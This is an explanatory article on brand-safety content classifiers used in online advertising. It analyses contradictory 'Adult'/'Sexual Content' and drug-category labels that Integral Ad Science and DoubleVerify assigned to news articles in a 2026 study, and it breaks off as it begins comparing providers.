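# Contradictory Safety Labels from a Single Content Classifier: How to Measure Them and What They Show

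## How automated safety ratings are made and used

A content classifier is a program that sorts web pages, posts or images by what they contain. Some companies, called providers here, run classifiers over web pages in bulk and sell the results as safety ratings. A provider labels each page safe or unsafe under each of a list of categories of sensitive content, such as "Alcohol" or "Violence". Labeling a page unsafe is called flagging it.

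Safety labels often differ even between categories so similar that one would expect them to match. In *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, Smith, Grossman and colleagues (2026) found that one provider's "Adult" and "Sexual Content" labels differed on 155 of the 179 news articles that either category flagged. This section describes how a rating system processes an article, which helps explain how such contradictions arise, and how advertisers use the ratings.

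### Brand safety and the companies that sell it

Advertisers buy these ratings for brand safety, which means keeping their ads away from content they do not want to appear beside. Much online advertising space is sold automatically, and the buyer never sees the page. A company's ads can therefore appear next to material that damages its reputation, and Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining brand safety* that the company can also end up paying the people who produced it. The term took hold in 2017, after The Times of London reported that ads from large brands were running beside extremist videos on YouTube. By the paper's count, more than 250 advertisers suspended their spending.

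The advertising industry distinguishes safety in this narrow sense, which concerns content unfit for any advertiser, from "suitability", which depends on the advertiser. *Understanding Brand Safety & Brand Suitability in a Contemporary Media Landscape* (2020), a guide from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body, illustrates suitability with two imaginary articles about alcohol. One lists drinks that get people drunk surprisingly fast, and the other pairs wines with a Thanksgiving turkey. Some brands would avoid the first but welcome the second. Ordinary news almost always raises questions of suitability rather than safety. For example, an airline may want to avoid a report on a murder trial, even though the report is very different from a terrorist video. The providers label both "unsafe".

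Smith and colleagues studied the providers Integral Ad Science (IAS), DoubleVerify and Oracle. IAS, whose labels conflicted in the figure above, is now a private company after the investment firm Novacap bought it in a deal worth about $1.9 billion (Integral Ad Science, 2025, *IAS Announces Completion of Acquisition by Novacap*). *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October IAS began rating the surroundings of ads inside ChatGPT for a small group of advertisers. DoubleVerify has belonged to the audience-measurement company Nielsen since November 30, 2026 (Manfredi, 2026, *Nielsen Closes $2.15 Billion DoubleVerify Acquisition*). Oracle has left the business, giving September 30, 2024 as the end date for its advertising services (Oracle, 2024), so its labels appear only in older data.

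### One article, from text to bid

Suppose a newspaper publishes a report on the trial of a man who sold ecstasy at a music festival. The provider's crawler, a program that visits pages and copies them, collects the text and metadata such as the title. It usually does this in advance, because the auctions that sell advertising space close in milliseconds, which leaves no time to analyse a page from scratch. Integral Ad Science said in 2017 that its method also used the links into and out of a page, and that it rescored pages repeatedly in case they changed.

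Older filters only searched for forbidden words, so they could flag harmless pages and miss ones they were meant to catch. In the IAB guide's standard example, a filter meant for gun violence flags a web address announcing a hundred "shooting stars" an hour. The guide also describes a page about a fatal crash with a drunk-driving suspect, which a filter that searched only the page's address would have missed because the address contained none of the words on its list. The providers now use machine-learning models that process the whole text, together with hand-written rules.

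For each category, the classifier computes a score, typically between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the text looks more like the examples of that category on which engineers trained the model. The provider then sets a threshold and flags any page that scores above it. If the festival report scores 0.62 for "Drugs" and the threshold is 0.5, the article is labelled unsafe under "Drugs". Further cut-offs can split the flagged pages into risk levels, such as low up to 0.7, medium up to 0.9, and high beyond that. The scores and cut-offs in this example are invented. Providers keep their models private and pass on only the labels, so an outsider cannot tell whether a "safe" page scored just below the threshold or far below it.

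The risk levels also lack a settled definition. Google's *About Integral Ad Science's media quality verification*, a help page for advertisers, puts alcohol, tobacco and partial nudity such as swimsuits at "moderate risk", which most brands can accept. It uses "high risk" for content that is graphic or moderately offensive but legal. Integral Ad Science's 2017 account also had a "very high" level. In the data that Smith and colleagues collected, the levels are low, medium and high, and they exist for only 18 of the company's 29 categories. For the other 11, the company records only that the category applies. The published descriptions are about how offensive the content is, but a classifier's score often reflects how strongly the text resembles a category, so a mild page could score high if it is clearly about alcohol. Providers have not made public whether they divide this score into risk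 levels or use a separate model for severity.

The provider stores the finished labels on its servers. When a reader opens the festival report, the newspaper's software offers the page's ad space for sale, and each advertiser's buying software looks up the page's address among the stored ratings. The advertiser has already chosen which categories to avoid and, where there are levels, how much risk to accept. This choice is a second kind of threshold, set by the customer, so two advertisers can receive the same "low" label and act on it differently. If the page falls in an avoided category, the software does not bid. Rijo notes in the explainer on brand safety that the standard auction format has no field for a safety rating. The label instead reaches the buyer as a segment, a numbered category that an advertiser can select in the buying software to avoid or target pages.

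All of this passes between servers, where outsiders can't see it. But some publishers also fetch the ratings through code on the page, so that their own ad-serving software can use them for advertisers who bought space directly. That exchange takes place in the reader's browser, where anyone with the right tool can read the labels. Smith and colleagues got their data this way.

### A separate yes or no for every category

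Many familiar classifiers pick one answer from a list. A program that identifies birds from photographs has to choose between "robin" and "wren", and choosing one rules out the other. Safety ratings can't work like that, since an article may well concern drugs, crime and death all at once. Providers need a multi-label classifier, a system that gives each item a separate verdict for every category. Write $s_k(x)$ for the score of article $x$ under category $k$, and $t_k$ for that category's threshold. The rule is then

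$$\text{label}_k(x) = \begin{cases} \text{unsafe} & \text{if } s_k(x) \ge t_k \\ \text{safe} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each label depends on one score and one threshold. Nothing in the rule compares category $k$ with any other category, however similar their names.

IAS, for instance, has a category called "Drugs" and another called "Illegal and Recreational Drugs". If the festival report scores 0.46 on the first and 0.58 on the second, and both thresholds are 0.5, it is labeled safe for drugs but unsafe for illegal drugs. Two categories allow four combinations of labels, two of which pair opposite labels. With 29 categories there are $2^{29}$ combinations, more than 536 million, even ignoring the risk levels, and the rule permits all of them, including those that make no sense.

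Most of the odd combinations should be rare in practice, because both scores come from the same text, and a story full of drug words will tend to raise both. This tendency holds only to the extent that the two models have learned similar things and the two thresholds are set at comparable points. If either condition fails, the labels will disagree more often, even if no part of the system has malfunctioned.

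A designer who wants a firmer link between categories has to add one. Google's ad-buying software, Display & Video 360, has its own sensitive categories, and Google's *Sensitive categories in Display & Video 360 brand safety targeting* defines "Suggestive" to include every page categorised as adult, though a page may be suggestive without being adult. To enforce this definition, the software has to copy the flag from the adult category to "Suggestive"; otherwise the two scores will remain independent.

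### Rated safe, safe by default, not rated

An article can be labelled "safe" for different reasons. A model may have analysed it and given it a low risk score. The system may label every article "safe" by default and change the label only when it finds a problem. Or nobody may have rated the article, and whoever handles the data has treated the missing rating as "safe".

Seven categories in the IAS data, including "Adult" and "Drugs", each have their own entry, with the value "veryLow", "low", "medium" or "high". Smith and colleagues describe "veryLow" as the default value, which means that the article is safe under that category. We can't tell from this value whether a model checked the article and found nothing or the default was never overwritten. The other 22 categories, including "Sexual Content" and "Illegal and Recreational Drugs", have no entry for "safe". A numeric code appears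 in a list only when the category applies. An article can therefore be rated "veryLow" in all seven categories and still have a list of codes, some of which are flags and others only topic markers for targeting ads.

Missing codes can distort a count of opposite labels. Of the 1,666 articles with some IAS data, 232 had no rating in the code list, and another 80 had the code list but not the seven separate entries. If the 232 blanks were counted as "safe", any of those articles with an "Adult" flag would appear to conflict with "Sexual Content", even though it had no rating in that category. Smith and colleagues therefore included only articles that the provider had assessed for both categories. They also left out 74 articles whose Oracle rating had not finished loading and read only "waiting".

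Buying software may treat a missing rating differently. According to Google's help page, Display & Video 360 does not bid when it has no IAS information about an address, so an advertiser who asks only to avoid alcohol also misses every page without that information. The software sends the new address to IAS and typically gets a rating within 24 hours, but a news story can get most of its readers in that time. Google separately lists some ad space as "unrateable", for example where the seller hides the page's address, and waiting does not produce a rating for it.

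### The shared list and its end

For a few years the industry had a common vocabulary for rating content. The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade body, set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019. According to WFA (2024), this was prompted by the mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the killer livestreamed on Facebook. GARM's framework of September 2020 named 11 categories of content, described a "floor" below which no ads should appear, and defined three risk levels for sensitive material above the floor. A later version added misinformation.

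GARM's list has a single category for "Adult & Explicit Sexual Content." DoubleVerify also has one category for adult and sexual content, while IAS has two. A shared list can define what a category name should cover, but each provider still has to build a classifier that follows it.

GARM closed in August 2024, after Elon Musk's social media company X sued the WFA and several advertisers over an alleged boycott. Marketing Week's *WFA makes ‘difficult decision’ to discontinue GARM following X lawsuit* reports that the alliance closed because it could not afford to fight the case in court. A US judge dismissed X's suit in March 2026, and the two sides settled in July. The WFA then said it would not revive GARM or create a similar programme, as Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026) reports.

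The largest advertising agencies can't easily write a replacement either. The FTC, the US competition and consumer protection agency, alleged that they had colluded by agreeing on a common floor instead of competing on the quality of their brand safety tools. WPP, Publicis and Dentsu accepted court orders that bar them from agreeing on common standards, and Omnicom and IPG are under a similar order. Havas was the last of the six agencies to come under an order. The orders don't bind providers such as IAS and DoubleVerify, which may still publish and revise their own definitions.

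### Who bears the cost of an error

When a provider flags a harmless page, the publisher loses bids and income. Smith and colleagues give the example of an article on breast cancer research that a system marks unsafe because of the word "breast". They also cite an estimate by the company CHEQ that American news publishers, who earned $12 billion from digital advertising in 2019, missed another $2.8 billion because of mistaken or overcautious blocking. That figure concerns keyword lists, so it is a poor guide to the losses caused by today's classifiers. The advertiser also loses a good placement, though this is less visible, and the IAB guide warns that it still pays for the space if the block comes after the purchase.

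A missed flag mainly hurts the advertiser, who has paid to appear beside something it asked to avoid. Both errors also affect readers. False flags take money away from reporting on war, crime and disease, which presumably leaves less of it to read. The effect is more direct when a platform uses a classifier to moderate users' posts, since a missed flag lets people see a harmful post and a false flag can remove a harmless one.

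Opposite labels can produce both kinds of loss on one page. The festival report, for example, is labelled safe under "Drugs" and unsafe under "Illegal and Recreational Drugs". An advertiser who avoids only the first category will bid on it, and one who avoids only the second will not, although both probably had the same sort of article in mind. An advertiser can guard against this by selecting both categories, but will then avoid more pages. The publisher cannot guard against it, because it does not choose its advertisers' providers or categories.

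## When two labels contradict each other

Whether a safe label and an unsafe label on the same text contradict each other depends on how the two categories are related. A classifier can reasonably label a report on a drunk-driving crash unsafe under "Alcohol" and safe under "Terrorism". If it labels a text unsafe under "Adult" but safe under "Sexual Content", that looks like a mistake.

A page has opposite labels when a provider flags it under one of two related categories but not the other. Opposite labels are a strict violation only when the published definitions of the two categories rule out that combination. Many opposite labels are not strict violations, and it takes some work to tell which ones are.

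### How categories can relate

Think of a category as the set of all pages that fit its definition. Two categories have the same meaning if exactly the same pages fit both. Category A lies inside category B if every page that fits A also fits B, while B has further pages of its own. The two partly overlap if some pages fit both and each also has pages that the other lacks. They exclude each other if no page can fit both. Each relation forbids different combinations of labels:

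| A | B | Same meaning | A inside B | Partial overlap | Mutual exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | unsafe | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| unsafe | safe | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| safe | unsafe | forbidden | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| safe | safe | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

A provider has little reason to sell the same category twice, but it can happen by accident. *IAS Segments*, a help page for the advertising company Quantcast's ad-buying software, matches GARM's categories to IAS segments. It assigns the segment "Online Piracy" to both piracy and "Spam or Harmful Content". An advertiser who relies on this matching will get the same verdict for both categories on every page.

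Containment is common because risk levels in ad-buying software work this way. In Quantcast's *Glossary of IAS Segment IDs*, the segment "Sexual Content - Medium Risk" also includes high-risk content and content below GARM's floor. A page in the high-risk segment but outside the medium-risk one would contradict that definition. But in the data that Smith and colleagues collected, a page rated "high" under "Adult" is not also rated "medium". So "medium" can mean one band of risk or everything from that band upward, and comparing a label of one kind with a label of the other will produce false contradictions.

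IAS's "Crime" and "Death, Injury or Military Conflict" categories partly overlap. A murder belongs in both, a bank robbery without casualties only in the first, and a fatal avalanche only in the second. The definitions allow every combination of these two labels, but a label can still be wrong, for example if the classifier flags the murder under neither.

When two labels are mutually exclusive, a classifier contradicts itself if it flags both. Opposite labels, where it flags one and not the other, are normal. In the IAS data, for example, a page can't be both low and high risk for the same category. A count of opposite labels would miss these contradictions.

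A summary label stands for several categories at once. It should be unsafe if at least one of its member categories is unsafe, and safe otherwise. With two members, A and B, the rule forbids half of the eight combinations:

| A | B | Summary label "safe" | Summary label "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | allowed | forbidden |
| unsafe | safe | forbidden | allowed |
| safe | unsafe | forbidden | allowed |
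| unsafe | unsafe | forbidden | allowed |

Let 1 mean unsafe and 0 mean safe, and let $a$, $b$ and $s$ be the labels under A, B and the summary. The labels must satisfy $a = b$ if A and B mean the same thing, $a \le b$ if B contains A, and $a + b \le 1$ if A and B are mutually exclusive. A summary label must satisfy $s = \max(a, b)$. If A and B only partially overlap, $a$ and $b$ can take any values.

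DoubleVerify has two summary labels, one for moderate and one for severe content. Smith and colleagues found the severe label on every article with a high risk for alcohol or profanity, but on none of the seven with a high risk for "Adult & Sexual" content, and could not explain why. If the severe label is supposed to include "Adult & Sexual", these are seven strict violations. Teads, another advertising company whose buying software offers these segments, says the severe label groups the most explicit categories that DoubleVerify's clients commonly avoid. Those presumably include high-risk sexual content, but Teads doesn't list them, so we can't be sure the seven articles are violations.

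### What IAS's definitions rule out

According to Teads's buying guide, IAS's "Sexual Content" category covers "sex, sexuality, pornography, and adult content" at every GARM risk level, including educational and scientific material. Neither Teads nor Quantcast describes the "Adult" category, and Google gives only its name. If "adult content" in Teads's description means the content that "Adult" is supposed to catch, then "Adult" is part of "Sexual Content", and a page that is unsafe under "Adult" but safe under "Sexual Content" is a strict violation. The reverse is allowed, since a page can concern sex without being adult content.

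Smith and colleagues expected the two categories to have similar ratings, but the definitions imply only a weaker relationship. They don't report how many of the 155 opposite labels went in each direction, so anywhere from 0 to 155 of them could be strict violations.

Teads describes "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" as including alcohol, tobacco, e-cigarettes and cannabis, regardless of context, although the name makes it sound like a part of "Drugs", which one would expect to cover medicines as well. Quantcast's translation matches "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" to the GARM category for illegal drugs, tobacco, vaping and alcohol. This match is no coincidence, because in a statement that GARM (2023) published, IAS reported that it had built GARM's categories and risk levels into its service.

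"Drugs" appears to be narrower than "Illegal and Recreational Drugs". Google lists it next to a separate IAS category for alcohol, and Integral Ad Science's 2017 press release *Brands Beware* lists "illegal drugs" and "alcohol" as separate risks. If "Drugs" still means illegal drugs, it lies inside "Illegal and Recreational Drugs", and a flag under "Drugs" alone is a strict violation.

The two categories might overlap only partly because of prescription medicine. "Drugs" could flag a story about the price of antidepressants that "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" doesn't, and the description of the latter is too open-ended to rule this out. IAS has a separate "Pharma" segment for drug trafficking, drug abuse and bad news about medicines, which is weak evidence that neither drug category was meant for pharmaceutical news.

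IAS gave opposite drug labels to 44 articles, flagging 33 only under "Drugs" and 11 only under "Illegal and Recreational Drugs". The number of strict violations depends on how the two categories relate. If "Drugs" is the broader category, as the names suggest, there are 11. If it is the narrower one, there are 33. If the two categories mean the same thing, all 44 are violations, and if they merely overlap, none are.

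Containment of "Drugs" is the best-supported reading, but the definitions are only moderately reliable. In GARM's *Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework*, the high-risk entry for spam is about glamorizing online piracy and matches the piracy entry word for word. This is almost certainly a copying error, and the buying guides repeat it in IAS's "Cyber Security - High Risk". Read literally, that definition requires a cyber security flag on an article that glorifies film piracy, but it would be odd to count a missing flag there as a classifier error.

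The guides define advertisers' segments, but Smith and colleagues collected publishers' codes, which are numbered differently. Applying the guides' definitions to those codes assumes that a category with the same name means the same thing in both sets.

### From contradiction to error

It is tempting to conclude from opposite labels that the classifier has made a mistake. Spelled out for categories A and B, the argument runs:

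1. Every page that belongs in A also belongs in B.
2. A page that is bad enough to be unsafe under A is bad enough to be unsafe under B.
3. Both labels record what the page is about.
4. The classifier rated this page unsafe under A and safe under B.
5. Therefore at least one of the two labels is wrong.

At least one of the two labels must be wrong. The "unsafe" label means that the page belongs in A, and therefore in B, but the "safe" label means that it doesn't belong in B.

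A contradiction alone doesn't show which label is wrong. Smith and colleagues describe an article, about a Samsung Galaxy phone update, that IAS rated high risk under "Drugs" and safe under "Illegal and Recreational Drugs". They found nothing in the article to justify the flag, so the "safe" label was right. Three other articles with contradictory drug labels mentioned hard drugs such as ketamine or ecstasy, so the flag was presumably right for those.

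Still, the argument gives a minimum number of errors without anyone having to read the articles. Let $v$ be the share of pages with a strict violation, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ the shares that the classifier gets wrong under each category. Each violation involves at least one error, so

$$e_A + e_B \ge v.$$

IAS flagged 46 articles under at least one drug category. If all 33 "Drugs"-only flags are strict violations, at least 33 of the 92 labels on the 46 articles are wrong, and one of the two categories is wrong on at least 17 articles. The true number of wrong labels may be much higher, because two matching labels can both be wrong.

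Each premise is open to challenge. The first may fail because categories with similar names may cover different things, as the drug pair shows. When Smith and colleagues compared providers, they refused to match IAS's "Drugs" with DoubleVerify's "Drug Abuse" because they considered abuse more severe. Within IAS, however, they expected "Adult" and "Sexual Content" to match, and did not go through the definitions. The published wording for these two categories supports containment fairly well, but not equality.

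The second premise fails if "unsafe" starts at different points in the two categories. If mild material counts as unsafe under A but not under B, both labels can be right. Even the top of the scale has no agreed meaning. Integral Ad Science's *brand safety glossary* describes high-risk content as possibly illegal, while Google's description of Integral's risk levels excludes illegal content.

However, a difference in standards could excuse an "Adult"-only flag only if "Sexual Content" had the stricter standard. If "Adult" is stricter, any page that meets its standard also meets the one for "Sexual Content", so the flag is still a contradiction. It is hard to believe that "Sexual Content" is stricter, because its description includes even educational pages.

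The objection is stronger for drugs. Of the 33 flags under "Drugs" alone, 30 were low risk, while all 11 flags under "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" alone were medium risk. This is roughly the pattern to expect if the second category did not cover mild mentions. But then its description, which includes content from low risk upward, would be false.

The third premise may fail because a label may record tone instead of topic. IAS sells several topics in two versions, such as "Politics" and "Politics - Negative Content". A cheerful profile of a mayor belongs only in the first. The name doesn't always show whether a label depends on tone. Teads describes "Cyber Security" as negative news or sentiment on the subject, whereas Quantcast describes the segment with the same number as news about it. A friendly report on a student hacking contest fits only Quantcast's description.

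Tone is a good explanation for flags under "Sexual Content" alone. If "Adult" requires a page to be lurid, a sober article about contraception will be flagged under "Sexual Content" but safe under "Adult". Tone is a poor explanation for flags under "Adult" alone, because the description of "Sexual Content" covers everything on the topic, lurid or not. It is also a poor explanation for why a page about drugs would be safe under "Illegal and Recreational Drugs", because that label's description disregards context.

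The fourth premise is less certain than it seems, because the provider may have assigned the "safe" label by default, without running a model on the page. The provider may also have rated the page under one category before an edit and under the other after it.

If one of these objections succeeds and both labels follow the provider's internal rules, then the published definitions must misdescribe those rules, because the definitions don't allow the combination. A strict violation therefore means that a label is wrong, the rating is missing or out of date, or the definitions are wrong. In every case, an advertiser who chose categories by reading the definitions has been misled.

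### Four test pages

The table applies the definitions to four kinds of page. For each, it gives the labels that IAS's published wording suggests and the combination that containment rules out.

| Page | Categories compared | Labels the wording suggests | Combination ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a sexual assault trial | "Adult" / "Sexual Content" | unclear / unsafe | unsafe / safe |
| Sex-education page | "Adult" / "Sexual Content" | probably safe / unsafe | unsafe / safe |
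| Story on medical cannabis | "Drugs" / "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" | unclear / unsafe | unsafe / safe |
| Swimwear advertisement | "Adult" / "Sexual Content" | unsafe / probably safe | unsafe / safe |

GARM's framework has an entry for news coverage under crime but none under adult content, so the trial report fits most naturally under crime. IAS extended the medium-risk level of "Sexual Content" to depictions of sexual acts in the news. DoubleVerify similarly rates news discussion of sexual acts as medium risk and "irresponsible treatment" of sex crimes as high risk, according to Quantcast's *Glossary of DV Segment IDs*. On IAS's wording, then, the trial report should be unsafe under "Sexual Content", but its label under "Adult" could be safe or unsafe.

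Smith and colleagues report 12 "extreme inconsistencies", articles on sexual assault, sex trafficking or rape that IAS rated safe in one category and at least medium risk in the other. Such an article is a strict violation if the safe rating was for "Sexual Content". The definitions permit a safe rating for "Adult" alone, though an advertiser who avoided only "Adult" might be unpleasantly surprised.

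The sex-education page is the clearest case in which opposite labels can both be correct. GARM treats educational material on sex as low risk, and Digiday uses a sex-education video as an example of low-risk content that an advertiser may find suitable. IAS's description of "Sexual Content" explicitly includes such material. "Adult" presumably excludes it, since the name doesn't suit lessons aimed at teenagers.

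Judged by the category's name, the story would be safe under "Illegal and Recreational Drugs", because medical cannabis is often legal and by definition not recreational. Judged by the category's description, which covers cannabis regardless of context, it is unsafe. Whether it is also unsafe under "Drugs" depends on whether that category follows the law and, if so, which jurisdiction's. Google defines its own "Drugs" category by recreational use, paraphernalia and cultivation, so a story about patients could be safe there and one about growers could be unsafe.

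The swimwear advertisement is a problem for containment. IAS counts swimsuits as moderate risk, and "Adult" is the only category on Google's list where they would fit. But a picture of someone in a swimsuit is not sex or pornography, and calling it "adult content" is a stretch. The most sensible labels are therefore moderate risk and not "Adult", a combination that containment forbids.

So "Adult" may cover some content that "Sexual Content" does not, and some flags under "Adult" alone may be harmless. DoubleVerify doesn't have this problem because it uses a single category, in which swimsuits are low risk and lingerie is medium risk. Some of the articles with IAS ratings came from fashion sites, where swimwear is most likely to appear, but most of the sample was other news, so swimwear can hardly account for a large share of it.

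### Convergent and discriminant validity

When two categories partly overlap, their definitions allow every combination of labels, so we can't learn much from the definitions alone. But if a provider never flagged the same article for both "Crime" and "Violence", something would clearly be wrong. Measurement theory, the study of how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, has tools for detecting such problems.

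In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske required that measures of the same thing agree (convergent validity) and that measures of different things differ (discriminant validity). Their method measures at least two traits, each in at least two ways, and compares all the correlations. Suppose a researcher measures sociability and anxiety, each with a questionnaire and with ratings from friends. The two sociability scores should agree with each other better than the sociability questionnaire agrees with the anxiety questionnaire. If they don't, the questionnaire scores probably depend more on how people fill in questionnaires than on how sociable they are.

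The IAS categories allow a small version of this. "Adult" should agree more closely with "Sexual Content" than with "Drugs", and "Drugs" should agree more closely with "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" than with "Sexual Content". Agreement within a pair doesn't prove the labels are correct, because two classifiers that both react to the word "breast" would both mislabel an article about cancer research.

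Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied these ideas to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They distinguish a construct, an idea that nobody can observe directly, from the procedure that turns it into a number. "Unsuitable sexual content" is a construct, and a classifier's score is one attempt to measure it. Two labels can contradict each other because one of two procedures measures the construct badly, or because the procedures measure different constructs. Checking more labels won't show which explanation is right until someone has decided what each category is for.

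On their account, a test of convergent validity also needs a comparison measure that researchers already have reason to trust. Smith and colleagues had none, because there was no set of human verdicts on the articles. They could show that the labels disagreed, but in most cases they could not show which one to believe.

How often two labels should agree depends on how their categories are related. If "Adult" and "Sexual Content" mean the same thing, every pair of opposite labels is evidence against convergent validity. If one category lies inside the other, perfect agreement would be a bad sign, because it would mean the broader category misses the extra content it is supposed to cover. When such a pair works well, nearly every page flagged under the narrower category is also flagged under the broader one, and many other pages are flagged only under the broader one. For drugs, many stories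 about beer and cigarettes should therefore be flagged only under "Illegal and Recreational Drugs". In the IAS ratings, however, three times as many articles are flagged only under "Drugs", which should be the narrower category, as only under "Illegal and Recreational Drugs".

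## Opposite ratings of the same news articles

Smith and colleagues mainly wanted to compare providers, and their paper has only a few paragraphs on contradictions within a single provider's ratings. They know of no earlier study that assessed widely used brand safety tools on news articles, so they had no earlier counts to compare with their own.

### How the ratings became visible

The publishers in the study use Google Ad Manager to choose ads. When a reader opens an article, the provider looks up a stored rating or computes a new one. The Google Publisher Tag, a piece of code on the page, then includes the rating in its ad request.

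Forbes's *Ad Inspector* displays this information. It is a bookmarklet, a small program that runs when someone clicks a browser bookmark, and it lists a page's ad spaces and the data attached to them. Forbes's engineers built it to check their own advertising, but it works on any page that uses Google's tag. Smith and colleagues wrote a crawler that opened each article and ran the tool. The crawler found DoubleVerify's codes on 16 sites, although AdExchanger, a trade publication, had reported when covering an earlier audit that IAS puts its ratings in a page's code and DoubleVerify does not.

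IAS rates "Adult" and "Drugs" in plain words such as "low", under the keys "adt" and "drg". It rates "Sexual Content" and "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" with numeric codes. For example, the list for one article in the study's appendix includes 3005150, 3005047 and 3005110. The team got the codes' meanings from a demand-side platform, a company whose software buys ads for advertisers. The team then discarded the codes that stood for keywords or for topics used to target ads.

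In both pairs of categories, one label came straight from the tag and the other depended on the key. If the key lacked a code for "Sexual Content", or the team discarded one by mistake, an article that IAS had flagged under both categories would look like a conflict. The paper doesn't describe any test of the key.

IAS has accused outsiders of misreading its data before. *Tens of thousands of news articles are labeled as unsafe for advertisers*, an audit by the advertising research company Adalytics, described what seemed to be advertisers' lists of blocked keywords. An IAS spokesperson said in 2021 that they were not. Smith's team had help from a company that relies on the codes to buy ads, which makes a large mistake less likely. IAS does not appear to have replied publicly to the 2026 study.

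### From 5,241 addresses to 1,666 articles

The team started from a published list of 5,397 news sites, ranked them by popularity and opened the top 250. The tags on 55 of these contained safety ratings. A publisher that asked to remain anonymous added four of its own sites. The team then removed six sites that always sent the crawler to a subscription page and two that were not in English, which left 51.

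For 47 of the sites, the crawler searched Google News for the site's name and took the first 100 articles. The anonymous publisher supplied about 150 addresses for each of its four sites. This produced 5,241 addresses. The team lost 889 of them to paywalls, broken links and measures against crawlers, and another 1,133 articles had no safety rating in their tags. The remaining 3,219 articles each had a rating from at least one provider. IAS rated 1,666 of them, DoubleVerify rated 1,261 and Oracle rated 1,053, with some articles rated by more than one provider.

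This way of choosing articles avoids an objection that DoubleVerify made to a different audit. According to Digiday, the company called that audit's results "entirely manufactured", in part because the researcher had searched for racist terms. Smith's sample is what Google News returned, apart from the addresses that the anonymous publisher supplied. But it is not a random sample of news, since a small local paper counts as much as CNN.

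An article with IAS data could show a conflict only if it had a rating in both formats, the plain words and the list of codes. The gaps described earlier leave at most 1,354 such articles. The Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail is also excluded, because its tags held only an overall verdict from IAS.

The paper gives no date for the crawl, but the crawl probably took place in the second half of September 2024. One of the paper's example articles reports that exploding Hezbollah pagers had killed nine people, which was the toll in the first reports on September 17, 2024. Oracle, which had planned to shut down its advertising services at the end of that month, was still returning ratings. If that date is right, the ratings are more than two years old, and IAS may have changed its models since.

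### "Adult" and "Sexual Content"

The table gives the results for both pairs of IAS categories. Each column counts only articles that IAS rated under both categories and flagged under at least one.

| | "Adult" and "Sexual Content" | "Drugs" and "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" |
|---|---|---|
| Both flagged, same risk level | 12 | 0 |
| Both flagged, different levels | 12 | 2 |
| Opposite labels, flag at low risk | 119 | 30 |
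| Opposite labels, flag at medium risk | 35 | 13 |
| Opposite labels, flag at high risk | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 179 | 46 |

IAS flagged only 24 of the 179 articles under both "Adult" and "Sexual Content", and gave half of those 24 different risk levels in the two categories. It flagged the other 155 under one category and rated them "safe" under the other. Most of these flags were "low risk", the smallest possible difference from "safe", but 36 were medium or high risk.

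At least 147 of the 155 conflicts were articles that IAS flagged under "Adult" but rated safe under "Sexual Content". The results section does not give this breakdown, but it can be inferred from charts in the appendix, which show "Adult" flags on nearly 190 articles and "Sexual Content" flags on at most 32. Since 24 articles had both flags, IAS flagged at most eight under "Sexual Content" alone.

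These are strict violations if "Adult" lies inside "Sexual Content", as IAS's published wording suggests.

Smith and colleagues found the 12 articles on sexual assault, sex trafficking or rape among the 36 conflicts at medium or high risk. At most eight of the 155 conflicts can involve a "Sexual Content" flag, so at least four of these 12 articles were flagged as "Adult" but rated safe for "Sexual Content". An advertiser who avoided only "Sexual Content" could have bought space beside them.

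The team also found an error of the opposite kind. IAS had rated an article about construction plans for a highway in Arizona as medium risk for adult content. The "safe" label is surely right here. The paper describes few of the other articles and does not report on the 119 conflicts at low risk, so the examples show that both missed flags and false flags occur, but not which is more common.

### The two drug categories

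There were fewer flags for drugs, and even less agreement. IAS flagged only two of the 46 articles under both categories. In 33 of the 44 conflicts, it flagged the article under "Drugs" alone, nearly always at low risk.

The paper's conclusion mistakenly gives 46 as the number of articles with opposite drug labels. The results section gives 44, and 46 is the number of articles with any drug flag.

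Smith's team checked the 14 conflicts at medium or high risk and mentioned four of them: the three articles that refer to hard drugs and the one about the Samsung phone update. Oracle rated the Samsung article safe for drugs. A sample row in the paper's appendix is probably this article, since it shows a Forbes page that IAS rated high risk for drugs and Oracle rated safe. The page also has a low-risk flag for illegal downloads.

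The codes may partly explain why there are no low-risk flags under "Illegal and Recreational Drugs" alone. Teads' *IAS Brand Suitability Taxonomy* has separate entries for medium and high risk in this category but none for low risk, so mild content falls only under the broad segment for the whole category. If publishers' tags work the same way, and a site's tags left out the broad segment, an article with a mild mention of drugs would look safe. Some of the 30 low-risk conflicts could then result from the coding. This would not explain the Samsung article, or the 11 articles that IAS flagged at medium risk under one drug category and rated safe under the other.

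### DoubleVerify's label for severe content

In DoubleVerify's data, seven articles at high risk for "Adult & Sexual" unexpectedly lack the summary label for severe content. The summary label for moderate content appears, as expected, on all 448 articles that DoubleVerify flagged under at least one category.

High-risk ratings are rare in the DoubleVerify data. There are seven for "Adult & Sexual", two for profanity and one for alcohol. The profanity and alcohol ratings fall on two articles, one of which has both, and these are the only articles with the severe label.

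A list from the ad-buying company IQM suggests that the severe summary label should include the seven articles. It puts "Adult & Sexual - High Risk" under the same severe-content heading as the summary label. Quantcast says high-risk content in this category includes nudity and pornography. IQM's heading doesn't show which categories determine the summary label, so this category may have been left out deliberately.

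Seven articles are too few to estimate an error rate. But the label appears in both cases of one kind and in none of the seven cases of the other, which looks more like a fixed rule than scattered mistakes. An advertiser who avoided only severe content could have bid on all seven articles. Avoiding moderate content would have kept the ads off them, but the advertiser would also have lost every other article that DoubleVerify flagged.

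### Disagreement between providers

Two providers can rate the same article differently without either contradicting itself, because each has its own categories and standards. Comparing their ratings still provides a useful baseline for judging the conflicts within IAS.

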